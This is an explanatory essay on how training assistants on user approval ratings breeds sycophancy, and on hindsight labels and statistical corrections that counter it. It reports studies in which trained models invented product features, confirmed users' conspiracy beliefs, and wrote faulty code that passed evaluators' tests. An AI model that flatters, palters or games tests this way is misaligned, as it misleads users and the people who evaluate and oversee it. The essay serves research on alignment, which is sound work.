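Someone may rate flattery highly because they mistook it for honest advice, in which case the label is faulty and better information should change it. But they may also have wanted to be flattered. The label then accurately records a preference they might defend on reflection, so a more reflective label could repeat it.

Some evidence suggests that people approve of sycophantic replies by mistake. The crowd-workers in the misconception test chose agreeable replies more often when the truth was harder to see. In the experiments on quarrels, participants described the approving assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the 2025 preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the disapproving one. In the second experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more affected by its approval. These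 people seem to have valued the reply partly because they mistook it for an outside opinion.

But people can also want support and know they are getting it, just as the Twitter users may simply have wanted to see their opponents attacked. After a bad week, the founder might ask an assistant to remind her why she started the business, and give its encouraging answer a thumbs-up. That answer needn't be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people benefit from thinking well of themselves, so a reply that makes them feel justified has some value to them apart from its use as advice.

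The disagreement continued in letters to *Science* in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote that sycophancy is "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference", but that questions remained about how to interpret the experiments. In response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that the right human standard depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. An adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider should agree with people at different rates, and users often want one assistant to be all of them.

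A thumbs rating doesn't record which role the user had in mind. If the founder gives a thumbs-up to praise she asked for and another to a poor review of her plan's risks, both are recorded as a 1. A reward model can separate the two cases when the request is explicit, but "What do you think of my plan?" could be a request for either. If most people who ask it want encouragement, the model will learn to also encourage the few who are about to sign a lease and need to know the risks.

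Several tests would help to separate a mistake from a taste. Applied to the founder, they might look like this:

| Test | If she mistook praise for advice | If she wanted the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her the assistant praises every plan | Her rating falls | Her rating stays about the same |
| Show her how quickly rival firms lose customers | Her rating falls | Her rating stays about the same |
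| Let her choose an assistant before she asks | She picks the candid one | She picks the encouraging one |
| Show her a candid answer beside the flattering one | She prefers the candid one | She still prefers the flattering one |

The first test could easily have been added to the live experiment. After collecting the ratings, the researchers told every participant whether the assistant had been designed to approve or disapprove. One more question at that point could have shown how much participants' approval of the assistant depended on not knowing this. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise proves insincere.

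Such a test needs a comparison group, because people may rate any assistant lower after learning that researchers had manipulated it. Suppose 80% of people approve of a flattering assistant and 65% approve of a candid one. After learning how each assistant worked, 55% still approve of the flattering one and 60% of the candid one. The flattering assistant has gone from 15 points ahead to 5 points behind, so its advantage depended on people not knowing how it worked. If approval after learning this had instead been 74% and 62%, the flattering assistant would still have led by 12 points, and most of its original advantage would look like a matter of taste.

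When a user later lowers her rating of a response that praised her, there can be more than one explanation. She may enjoy praise only while she believes it is sincere, which would mean she wants to have earned it. That would still be a reason against training on her first rating, since an assistant that praises everyone gives her only an imitation of earned praise.

The choice people make in advance is the hardest test to interpret. They may pick the candid assistant because it seems the respectable choice, or because criticism, like the cost in the earlier investment example, is easier to accept when it is still some way off. If the founder sincerely wants candour beforehand and flattery when the answer arrives, evidence about her plan can't settle which preference the developer should follow.

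The experiments on quarrels also lacked a side-by-side test. Each participant dealt with only one kind of adviser and rated it on its own, as users do with a thumbs button. Those who got flattering replies never saw candid ones, so they couldn't choose between the two.

Even if users' preference for agreement is real, developers have a reason not to train on it when the user is asking about a quarrel. The other person may be waiting for an apology and never gets to rate the advice. The user's rating, whether collected immediately or a month later, leaves out any harm to that person, so developers who want to account for that harm have to measure it separately, as Cheng and colleagues did when they asked about willingness to apologise.

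## When reflective labels resist sycophancy and when they fail

If users rate flattery highly because they mistake it for good advice, they should rate it lower once they see its results. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). The evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it, so nobody has to wait for the real outcome or suffer the consequences of bad advice.

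### Rating a forecast or an outcome

When the founder of the meal-kit business gives a thumbs-up to the praise for her plan, she is partly rating a forecast. The value of the advice depends on future results that she has to guess, and the answer she is rating has just influenced her guess. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making her more hopeful, even if she ends up no better off.

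Liang and colleagues define two values that separate the forecast from the outcome. Let *s* stand for the facts that matter to her, such as how long local customers keep a meal-kit subscription. Let EU(*s*) be how well she can expect to do if those are the facts, given what she does next. The *foresight value* of a conversation is the average of EU(*s*) over her own beliefs about the facts. The *hindsight value* is the average over the beliefs of a *world model*, which predicts what would actually happen:

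$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{user's beliefs}}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{world model}}\left[EU(s)\right]$$

The assistant's answer can change the founder's beliefs, but it can't directly influence the world model if the developer keeps the conversation out of that model's prompt. The answer still affects the hindsight value through what she decides to do, which is the effect a developer wants to reward.

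Suppose that signing the kitchen lease is worth 10 to the founder if customers stay and −10 if they leave, and that the real chance of their staying is 20%. Signing then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and not signing is worth 0. The flattering answer convinces her that the chance is 80%, so she signs and values the advice at +6. A frank answer leaves her estimate at 20%, so she doesn't sign and values the advice at 0. The flattering answer therefore scores 6 points higher than the frank one on foresight value but 6 points lower on hindsight value.

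The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it estimates the chance at 40%, signing is worth −2 and the frank answer still scores higher. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort such errors, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. But training can exploit them. If the world model estimated the chance at 60%, signing would be worth +2, and an assistant trained on its outcomes would learn to talk people into leases.

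How far ahead the evaluator can see also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step can vary by at most *R*, then a comparison of two courses of action made after *N* steps can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

If each month is worth between 0 and 1 to the founder and counts for 10% less than the previous month, her whole future is worth at most 10. A comparison made after one month could be wrong by up to 8.1. The maximum error falls to 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. These are worst cases, but they show how little one month may reveal about a business she hopes will last for years.

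### What hindsight training changed

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop, and ran similar tests with restaurants and online courses. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the evaluator. For each kind of advice, it produced 10,000 training comparisons of the service at two shops. In standard training, it compared the shops without being told any outcome, while in hindsight training it was first told whether the purchase had the required feature.

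The researchers also measured how well the customers really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A product with the feature scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1. The results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, were:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
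|---|---|---|
| Standard, with immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the almost perfectly satisfied customers bought something without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training largely removed that incentive, and it still helped when the chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

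Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with standard training and one with hindsight training, on 200 people. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

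| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the immediate ratings is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. After the outcome, the gap reversed and grew to more than one point.

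Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot with hindsight training, but not significantly for the one without it. People who get accurate information can judge a purchase fairly well at once, so thumbs ratings may be more trustworthy when the assistant is already honest.

Hindsight was unusually easy in the shop because one fact settled whether the advice had been good, and the buyer learned it within minutes. Participants were also shopping for imaginary products to meet a requirement someone else had set. The founder's outcome would be much harder to interpret, since a business can fail after good advice or succeed after bad advice.

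The training labels came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues checked its judgements against people's. In each of ten scenarios, 30 participants chose between two shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts. Participants chose after talking to the chatbots and deciding what to buy, so the check is a better test of how well the model imitates immediate judgements than of how well it imitates hindsight ratings.

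The improvement on a separate test of sycophancy was small. The test, part of the general benchmark TrustLLM, measures how much a model's responses shift when the user's stated preference changes. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, where lower is better. Standard training raised this to 0.700 and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667, a reduction of less than 3% from the original. Average accuracy on the benchmark's tests of made-up information improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50. This difference makes sense because the simulated customers had needs but no opinions, so the chatbot could learn to stop inventing product features without learning to disagree with users.

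Liang and colleagues also report a case in which hindsight training went wrong. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have learned only that its racks were adjustable, which gave them no reason to complain. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, while the $770 model would have scored 1.

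The researchers blame *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only about the chosen product. In simulation, *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything, aligned satisfaction with utility. Real users never get oracle hindsight. The founder can see how her business turned out, but not how it would have turned out if the assistant had told her about a cheaper kitchen.

### Ratings of real conversations

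Real users sometimes return to a conversation after acting on advice, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked at how they rate it. They used the collection of more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations described earlier. A language model flagged those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-ups with the baseline for all rated conversations:

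| What the assistant might distort | Example | Approval where there was a risk | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a theory that the user is being followed | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | It decides who is in the wrong in a relationship | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | It scripts a message that the user sends unchanged | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

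The low approval in the last column partly follows from how the researchers found these cases, so it supports hindsight ratings less strongly than it appears to. The signs of distorted judgements and actions often included regret, such as a user writing that they should have trusted their intuition. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Still, the finding shows that an ordinary thumbs button can collect a hindsight rating if the user comes back to the same conversation with bad news.

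People who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations, which is a more serious problem for reflective labels. Nothing had happened to make them doubt what the assistant had confirmed. In some flagged conversations, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were conspiring against them, and the assistant agreed. Someone who interprets events this way might only find more proof if given another month.

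Errors of this kind may also be more common. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and of distorted actions in 0.018%, though the second figure may be too low because many people who regret an action probably never tell the assistant. In flagged conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common risk to users' beliefs, and outright invention was rare.

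The higher approval of risky conversations doesn't prove that users liked the risky parts. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so someone might approve of one with forty useful replies despite a single reply that encouraged a false belief. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was also imprecise. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, so some conversations it called moderate may have been mild. But the pattern held across every subject the researchers examined, so the subject of the conversation doesn't seem to fully explain it.

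If users tend to approve of such conversations, a reward model trained on human preferences might favour them too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out answers that might distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers examined the effect of keeping the highest-scoring one.

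Choosing from more answers didn't make risky ones much more or less common. The reward model therefore didn't have the strong preference for them that the thumbs ratings seemed to show. But it didn't protect users either, because it sometimes chose a risky answer when a safer one was available. Mistakes by the model that graded the answers could have hidden a modest preference for or against risky answers.

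### Three conditions for resistance

The shopping experiment and the Claude ratings suggest three conditions under which a reflective label resists sycophancy:

1. The error has surfaced by the time someone gives the label.
2. The judge has evidence that doesn't come from the assistant.
3. The judge isn't the person the assistant flattered.

The founder's lease shows how each condition can fail. She will keep preferring the flattering answer as long as she believes customers are more likely than not to stay. If a slow first month lowers her estimate from 80% to 60%, signing still seems worth +2, so a survey at that point would record the wrong verdict: she is still grateful for the encouragement. If her estimate falls to 40% over another two months, signing seems worth −2, and a survey would correctly record that she wishes the assistant had been frank.

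She might also ask the assistant why orders are slow. If it replies that every great brand starts this way, her estimate could stay at 80% despite the empty order book, because she is relying on the assistant to explain the poor results. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, but a developer surveying real users can't remove it from their memories. The nearest equivalent would be to show the founder her sales beside figures from similar businesses before asking for a rating.

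Even with perfect evidence, she may value having been encouraged. Suppose she accepts that signing was worth −6, but the encouragement was worth 4 to her. The flattering answer then totals −2, so she still prefers the frank one. If the encouragement was worth 7, the total is +1, and she prefers the flattering answer despite knowing how much signing hurt her. An outside judge doesn't get that pleasure from the answer.

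The labels in the two studies fit the first two conditions well:

| Label | Error had surfaced | Independent evidence | Judge not flattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' immediate ratings | No | No | No | They rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one |
| Shoppers' ratings after the outcome | Yes | Yes | No | They marked the misleading chatbot down |
| Claude users who regretted acting | Yes | Usually | No | Approval was below baseline |
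| Claude users who adopted false beliefs | No | Little | No | Approval was above baseline |

The shoppers gave sound ratings even though the chatbot's answers were meant to please them. But a false claim about a television hardly flatters the buyer, so a liking for praise didn't bias their ratings. The third condition probably matters more when an answer concerns the user's own character or conduct, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

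The conditions are also hard to meet together. The user is often the only person who knows how things turned out, but she is also the one the assistant flattered. A paid rater has no stake in the praise but usually sees only the answer. With the user's permission, a developer could give an outside rater a record of what happened.

### Evaluators who tried hard and were still misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that paid evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, even though it wasn't flattering them. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more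 money for correct judgements.

Each evaluator judged answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and one trained on judgements about this particular task. The programming reward was a pair of simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose:

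| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become more convincing. On the reading task, they invented better evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

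Independent evidence helps only if the judge has time to use it. The readers could look at the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), which would take around a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, the readers could check a few claims at most and had to take much of the argument on trust. Readers without a time limit had supplied the answer key for the same questions.

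The programmers' evidence had a different weakness, because the model had been trained to pass tests like theirs. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they built the training reward from the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program failed at least one of the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. A check becomes less independent when training rewards the assistant for passing similar checks.

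### Faults in the experiment

The training in this study had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained did receive the passage, but in about 86–88% of cases the text was cut too short to contain the information needed to answer the question.

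Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the main way left to raise its score was to become more persuasive.

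The evidence from the replication is also limited. When the researchers reproduced the original experiment, accuracy fell somewhat as the reward rose. In another run, they kept the new model and the other changes but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training. Accuracy hardly improved but didn't fall, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result. They re-ran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the tests on people. For the programming task, they found that the training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

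Critics of the study by Wen and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training with paid raters does so as much as the study reported. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. Persuasive answers can mislead careful people who have little time, whatever made those answers persuasive.

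The missing passages also point to a possible problem with reflective labels. The task-specific reward model learned from the verdicts of people who had judged arguments without a time limit. They hadn't read the whole story either, but they had other help in judging whether an argument was right, which the reward model lacked. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness, because a reward model has to score a new answer before anyone knows the outcome. If the founder reports that she lost a lease because of the praise, the reward model can learn from this only if something in her question or the answer, such as a missing customer retention figure, tends to go with bad outcomes.

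Later work also found that satisfaction can rise as honesty falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's marketplace advice before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses got a perfect rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering is especially hard to catch with hindsight ratings, because a user who checks each statement will find nothing false.

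Training models on a better target does seem to help. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of convincing, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do this for questions with an answer key, but not for tasks without one, such as writing a plan for a meal-kit business.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Asking raters to explain their choices may make a label look more reflective than it is. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, a fifth of the total, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of the four they were shown.

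Many participants wrote reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a company couldn't identify them by checking for effort.

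The experiment shows that a plausible reason is weak evidence that a rater thought before choosing. Wu suggests having people commit to explicit criteria before they judge, which at least puts the reasoning before the choice. The 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary labels, because labelling companies don't swap people's choices and the original choice would still be on record. Some participants may also have noticed something odd without saying so. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications matched the original choice even though the participant hadn't objected.

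Language models that act as judges have a related weakness. Wu asked 15 of them to choose between answers, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always detected the error, helped by the reasoning they had written earlier in the conversation. But when Wu correctly named their choice and pressed them to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Nobody argues with the judge in hindsight simulation, but a judge this easily swayed may not be much harder to persuade than a flattered user if the assistant's answer includes arguments in its own favor.

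Unreliable labels do the most damage where the choice is close. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a public dataset before training reward models on them. Reversing the pairs with the clearest winners did relatively little damage to the models, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what they learned. Moderate error rates are also hard to detect with the usual test, which counts how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, accuracy on this test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two reward models, reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers.

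## Correcting plentiful ratings with a small set of reflective labels

A developer with a million thumbs ratings and a thousand reflective labels can use both. The reflective labels show how the ratings go wrong, and the developer can then correct for that error in all the other conversations. The work has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from everything people do with the assistant, including conversations that nobody rated.
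2. Collect a reflective label on each one, from the user at a later date or from a specialist with time to check.
3. Learn how thumbs ratings and other signals, such as typed complaints, relate to those labels.
4. Use that relation to predict a reflective label for every other conversation.
5. After each change to the assistant, draw a fresh random sample and compare the predictions with new reflective labels.

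The sample has to be random because the developer assumes that what holds in the labelled conversations also holds in the rest. If only 2% of users answer a delayed survey, the correction takes on whatever bias those users have. Specialists can judge every conversation in the sample, which avoids that problem but loses the user's knowledge of what happened next.

### Anchoring on "See less often"

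One way to learn the relation is to use a rare signal that is almost never wrong to estimate how well the common signals indicate value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) tried this with Twitter's notifications. A user could open a notification about a tweet and then reply, retweet or linger, or could click "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody who clicked "See less often" had valued the tweet, and they called this trusted signal an *anchor*. From three days of data, they estimated the chance that a user valued a tweet, given everything else the user did with it.

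An anchor can miss most of the bad items and still work, as long as it misses the same share of them whatever else the user did. In the simplest case,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{rating}) = \frac{P(\text{anchor} \mid \text{rating})}{P(\text{anchor} \mid \text{bad})}$$

For an assistant, the anchor might be a user's later statement that an answer had failed her on something important. Suppose half of a set of conversations have a thumbs-up and the other half a thumbs-down. Users later flag 4% of those with a thumbs-up and 16% of those with a thumbs-down, or 10% overall. If the developer assumes that half of all the conversations were bad, users must have flagged 10/50, or 20%, of the bad ones. Then 4/20, or 20%, of the thumbs-up conversations were bad, along with 80% of the thumbs-down ones. The 50% figure is a guess, but raising it to 60% changes the results to 24% and 96%, which leaves their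 ratio the same.

The calculation fails if people who liked an answer are less willing to admit that it misled them, as the flattered founder of the meal-kit business might be. Suppose users flag only 10% of the bad answers they had praised, but 27% of the bad answers they had marked down. The same 4% and 16% would then mean that about 40% of the thumbs-up conversations were bad, twice the developer's estimate.

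Twitter's data had a similar problem. People were more likely to click "See less often" after opening a tweet, probably because they needed to see it before judging it. When the researchers left this relationship out of the model, opening a tweet seemed to lower the chance that the user valued it from an assumed starting point of 50% to 32%. Once they included it, opening a tweet raised the chance to 65%, watching a video raised it to 77% and replying raised it to 93%. The model also learned from combinations of signals. A long visit to Twitter was strong evidence of value if the user had entered the app through the notification (91%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (64%). The weighted sum usually used for ranking can't make that distinction.

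These figures are plausible, but Milli and colleagues had already rejected models that gave implausible ones, so plausibility is weak evidence that the figures are right. They also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a better test, but they didn't do this.

Choosing an anchor also requires research into why people press the button. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favorite" button because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. Meta AI's users gave hearts as they were leaving, so a heart would make a poor anchor for the same reason.

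### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* needs no theory about when people press buttons. It needs a random sample of reflective labels and a *proxy*, which is a cheap prediction for every conversation. Thumbs ratings can't be the proxy by themselves because most conversations have none, but a reward model's predicted chance of a thumbs-up can. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch*, the estimate is the average prediction over all cases plus the average error on the labelled ones:

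$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Here *f* is the prediction, *y* is the reflective label, *N* is the number of conversations without a reflective label and *n* is the number with one. For example, a reward model might predict an average approval of 75% over 100,000 conversations. On 1,000 conversations with reflective labels, its predictions average 74%, but users endorsed 59%. The average error is −15 points, so the corrected estimate of the share of users who were well served is 60%.

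Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, but a bad proxy adds noise. If the predictions vary as much as the labels and correlate with them at only 0.2, the estimate has 1.6 times the variance of an average of the 1,000 labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the predictions an adjustable weight, λ:

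$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

In the example, the labelled conversations happened to look slightly worse than the rest to the reward model (74% against 75%). With λ = 1 the developer adds the whole point to the labelled average of 59%, and with λ = 0 she adds nothing. When predictions are so plentiful that their overall average is known almost exactly, the variance is

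$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the labels or the predictions and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ<sub>y</sub>/σ<sub>f</sub>. Putting that back into the formula leaves (1 − ρ²)σ<sub>y</sub>²/*n*, so the variance falls by the square of the correlation. For a true endorsement rate of 60%, this gives:

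| Correlation | Fall in variance | Standard error with 1,000 labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.55 points | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.52 points | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.34 points | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.11 points | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.68 points | 190 |

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey models typically achieve a correlation of 0.2. A proxy that weak saves 40 labels in 1,000, or $2,000 if a specialist's judgement costs $50. A correlation of 0.7 would save $24,500. A very biased proxy can still be useful because the labelled cases remove the bias, but a weakly correlated one can't replace reflective labels.

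Measured savings in human judgements have been modest. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used AI judges as the proxy when estimating how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. They needed up to 12.2% fewer human judgements with an off-the-shelf judge, and up to 24.8% fewer after training the judge on people's existing judgements of other chatbots. These savings correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.5 between the AI judges' verdicts and people's. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports that, in a test on written summaries, an automatic metric made each human judgement worth only 1.06 judgements. Changing the task given to the human judges raised this to 1.15, so better questions for people can help as much as better predictions. Both studies used ordinary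 verdicts rather than hindsight ratings. No comparable figure for thumbs ratings and hindsight ratings of a general assistant appears to be public, and the correlation may well be lower.

With few labels, even the best weighting can do harm, because the developer has to estimate λ from those same labels. Mani and colleagues show that for labels that follow a bell curve, the proxy helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). At a correlation of 0.2, that takes more than 27 labels. A developer who spreads 1,000 labels over 50 topics has 20 per topic, and would need a correlation above about 0.24 on every topic. Yes-or-no labels follow somewhat different rules, but the result is still a reason not to correct each topic separately.

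The developer can sometimes save more labels with the same proxy by recalibrating it first. Recalibration can help because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, as *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) points out. Suppose users endorse 40% of the answers with low predicted approval, 80% of those in the middle and 40% of those at the top, where flattery is common. If the three groups are equally large and their predicted approval is evenly spaced, the correlation is zero and the proxy looks useless. Replacing each prediction with its group's endorsement rate raises the correlation to about 0.38 and saves 14% of the labels.

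With the method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a developer can also randomly sample some kinds of conversation at a higher rate than others, then divide each error by the chance of having picked that conversation. For example, she might label one in ten conversations about money and one in a hundred of the others, then count each error 10 times in the first group and 100 times in the second. The estimate stays unbiased, and she learns more about the conversations in which the proxy is least reliable.

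### Correcting the score of a single answer

A corrected average is enough to compare two versions of an assistant. A reward model has to score individual answers, and ratings can be more misleading for some answers than for others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of clean labels to estimate two error rates for each answer. One is the chance μ that a good answer gets a bad rating, and the other is the chance ν that a bad answer gets a good one. If a developer knows both, she can work backwards from the ratings:

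$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{P(\text{thumbs-up}) - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

With invented error rates, the correction can reverse the order of two kinds of answer:

| | Flattering answers | Frank answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that get a thumbs-up (ν) | 40% | 5% |
| Good answers that get a thumbs-down (μ) | 10% | 30% |
| Ratings that are thumbs-up | 70% | 55% |
| Estimated share of good answers | 60% | 77% |

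The researchers train a small network to estimate the error rates, adjusting it until the corrected ratings resemble the clean labels on similar answers. They then train the reward model with a modified loss. If the estimates are right, this loss is on average the same as the loss from clean labels.

They tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and deliberately corrupting the rest. They measured the reward model's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in clean labels that its predictions explain. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels scored −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average. The correction raised this to 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the score from 0.652 to 0.803. Using a single error rate for all answers gave only 0.100 on HelpSteer, so a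 little under half of the gain there came from letting the rate vary between answers. The corrected reward model also produced a safer assistant. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on a test of responses to harmful requests after training against it, compared with 0.665 after training against the uncorrected one.

The researchers generated the errors with a rule that was fairly easy to learn, and the errors in real thumbs ratings may be less regular. Their main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained only on the 5% of clean labels, so it doesn't show how much the corrupted labels contributed. The method also requires μ + ν to be below 1, which means that good answers must be more likely than bad ones to get a thumbs-up. That may be false for some kinds of flattery. If users approve of 90% of answers that wrongly tell them they were right in a quarrel, and 80% of answers that correctly tell them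 so, then ν is 0.9 and μ is 0.2. The formula would then treat the ratings as evidence in the wrong direction.

### When training changes the answers

Every correction so far assumes that the relation between ratings and reflective labels stays the same, but training the assistant on the corrected ratings can change it. Suppose users later endorse 90% of the frank answers they gave a thumbs-up and 40% of the flattering ones. If one in ten thumbs-ups goes to a flattering answer, users endorse 85% of thumbs-up answers overall. The developer calibrates on that figure and trains the assistant to earn thumbs-ups. If half of the thumbs-ups now go to flattering answers, users endorse only 65% overall, so the old correction is 20 points too high, even though users judge each kind of answer as they did before.

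Training can also exploit the prediction directly. A model that predicts the founder's later verdict might learn that answers which mention a risk tend to get better verdicts a month later. An assistant trained against it could praise her plan as before and add that customer retention "can be a challenge". The predicted verdict would improve, but her decision about the lease would probably stay the same. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, except that the proxy predicts a better label.

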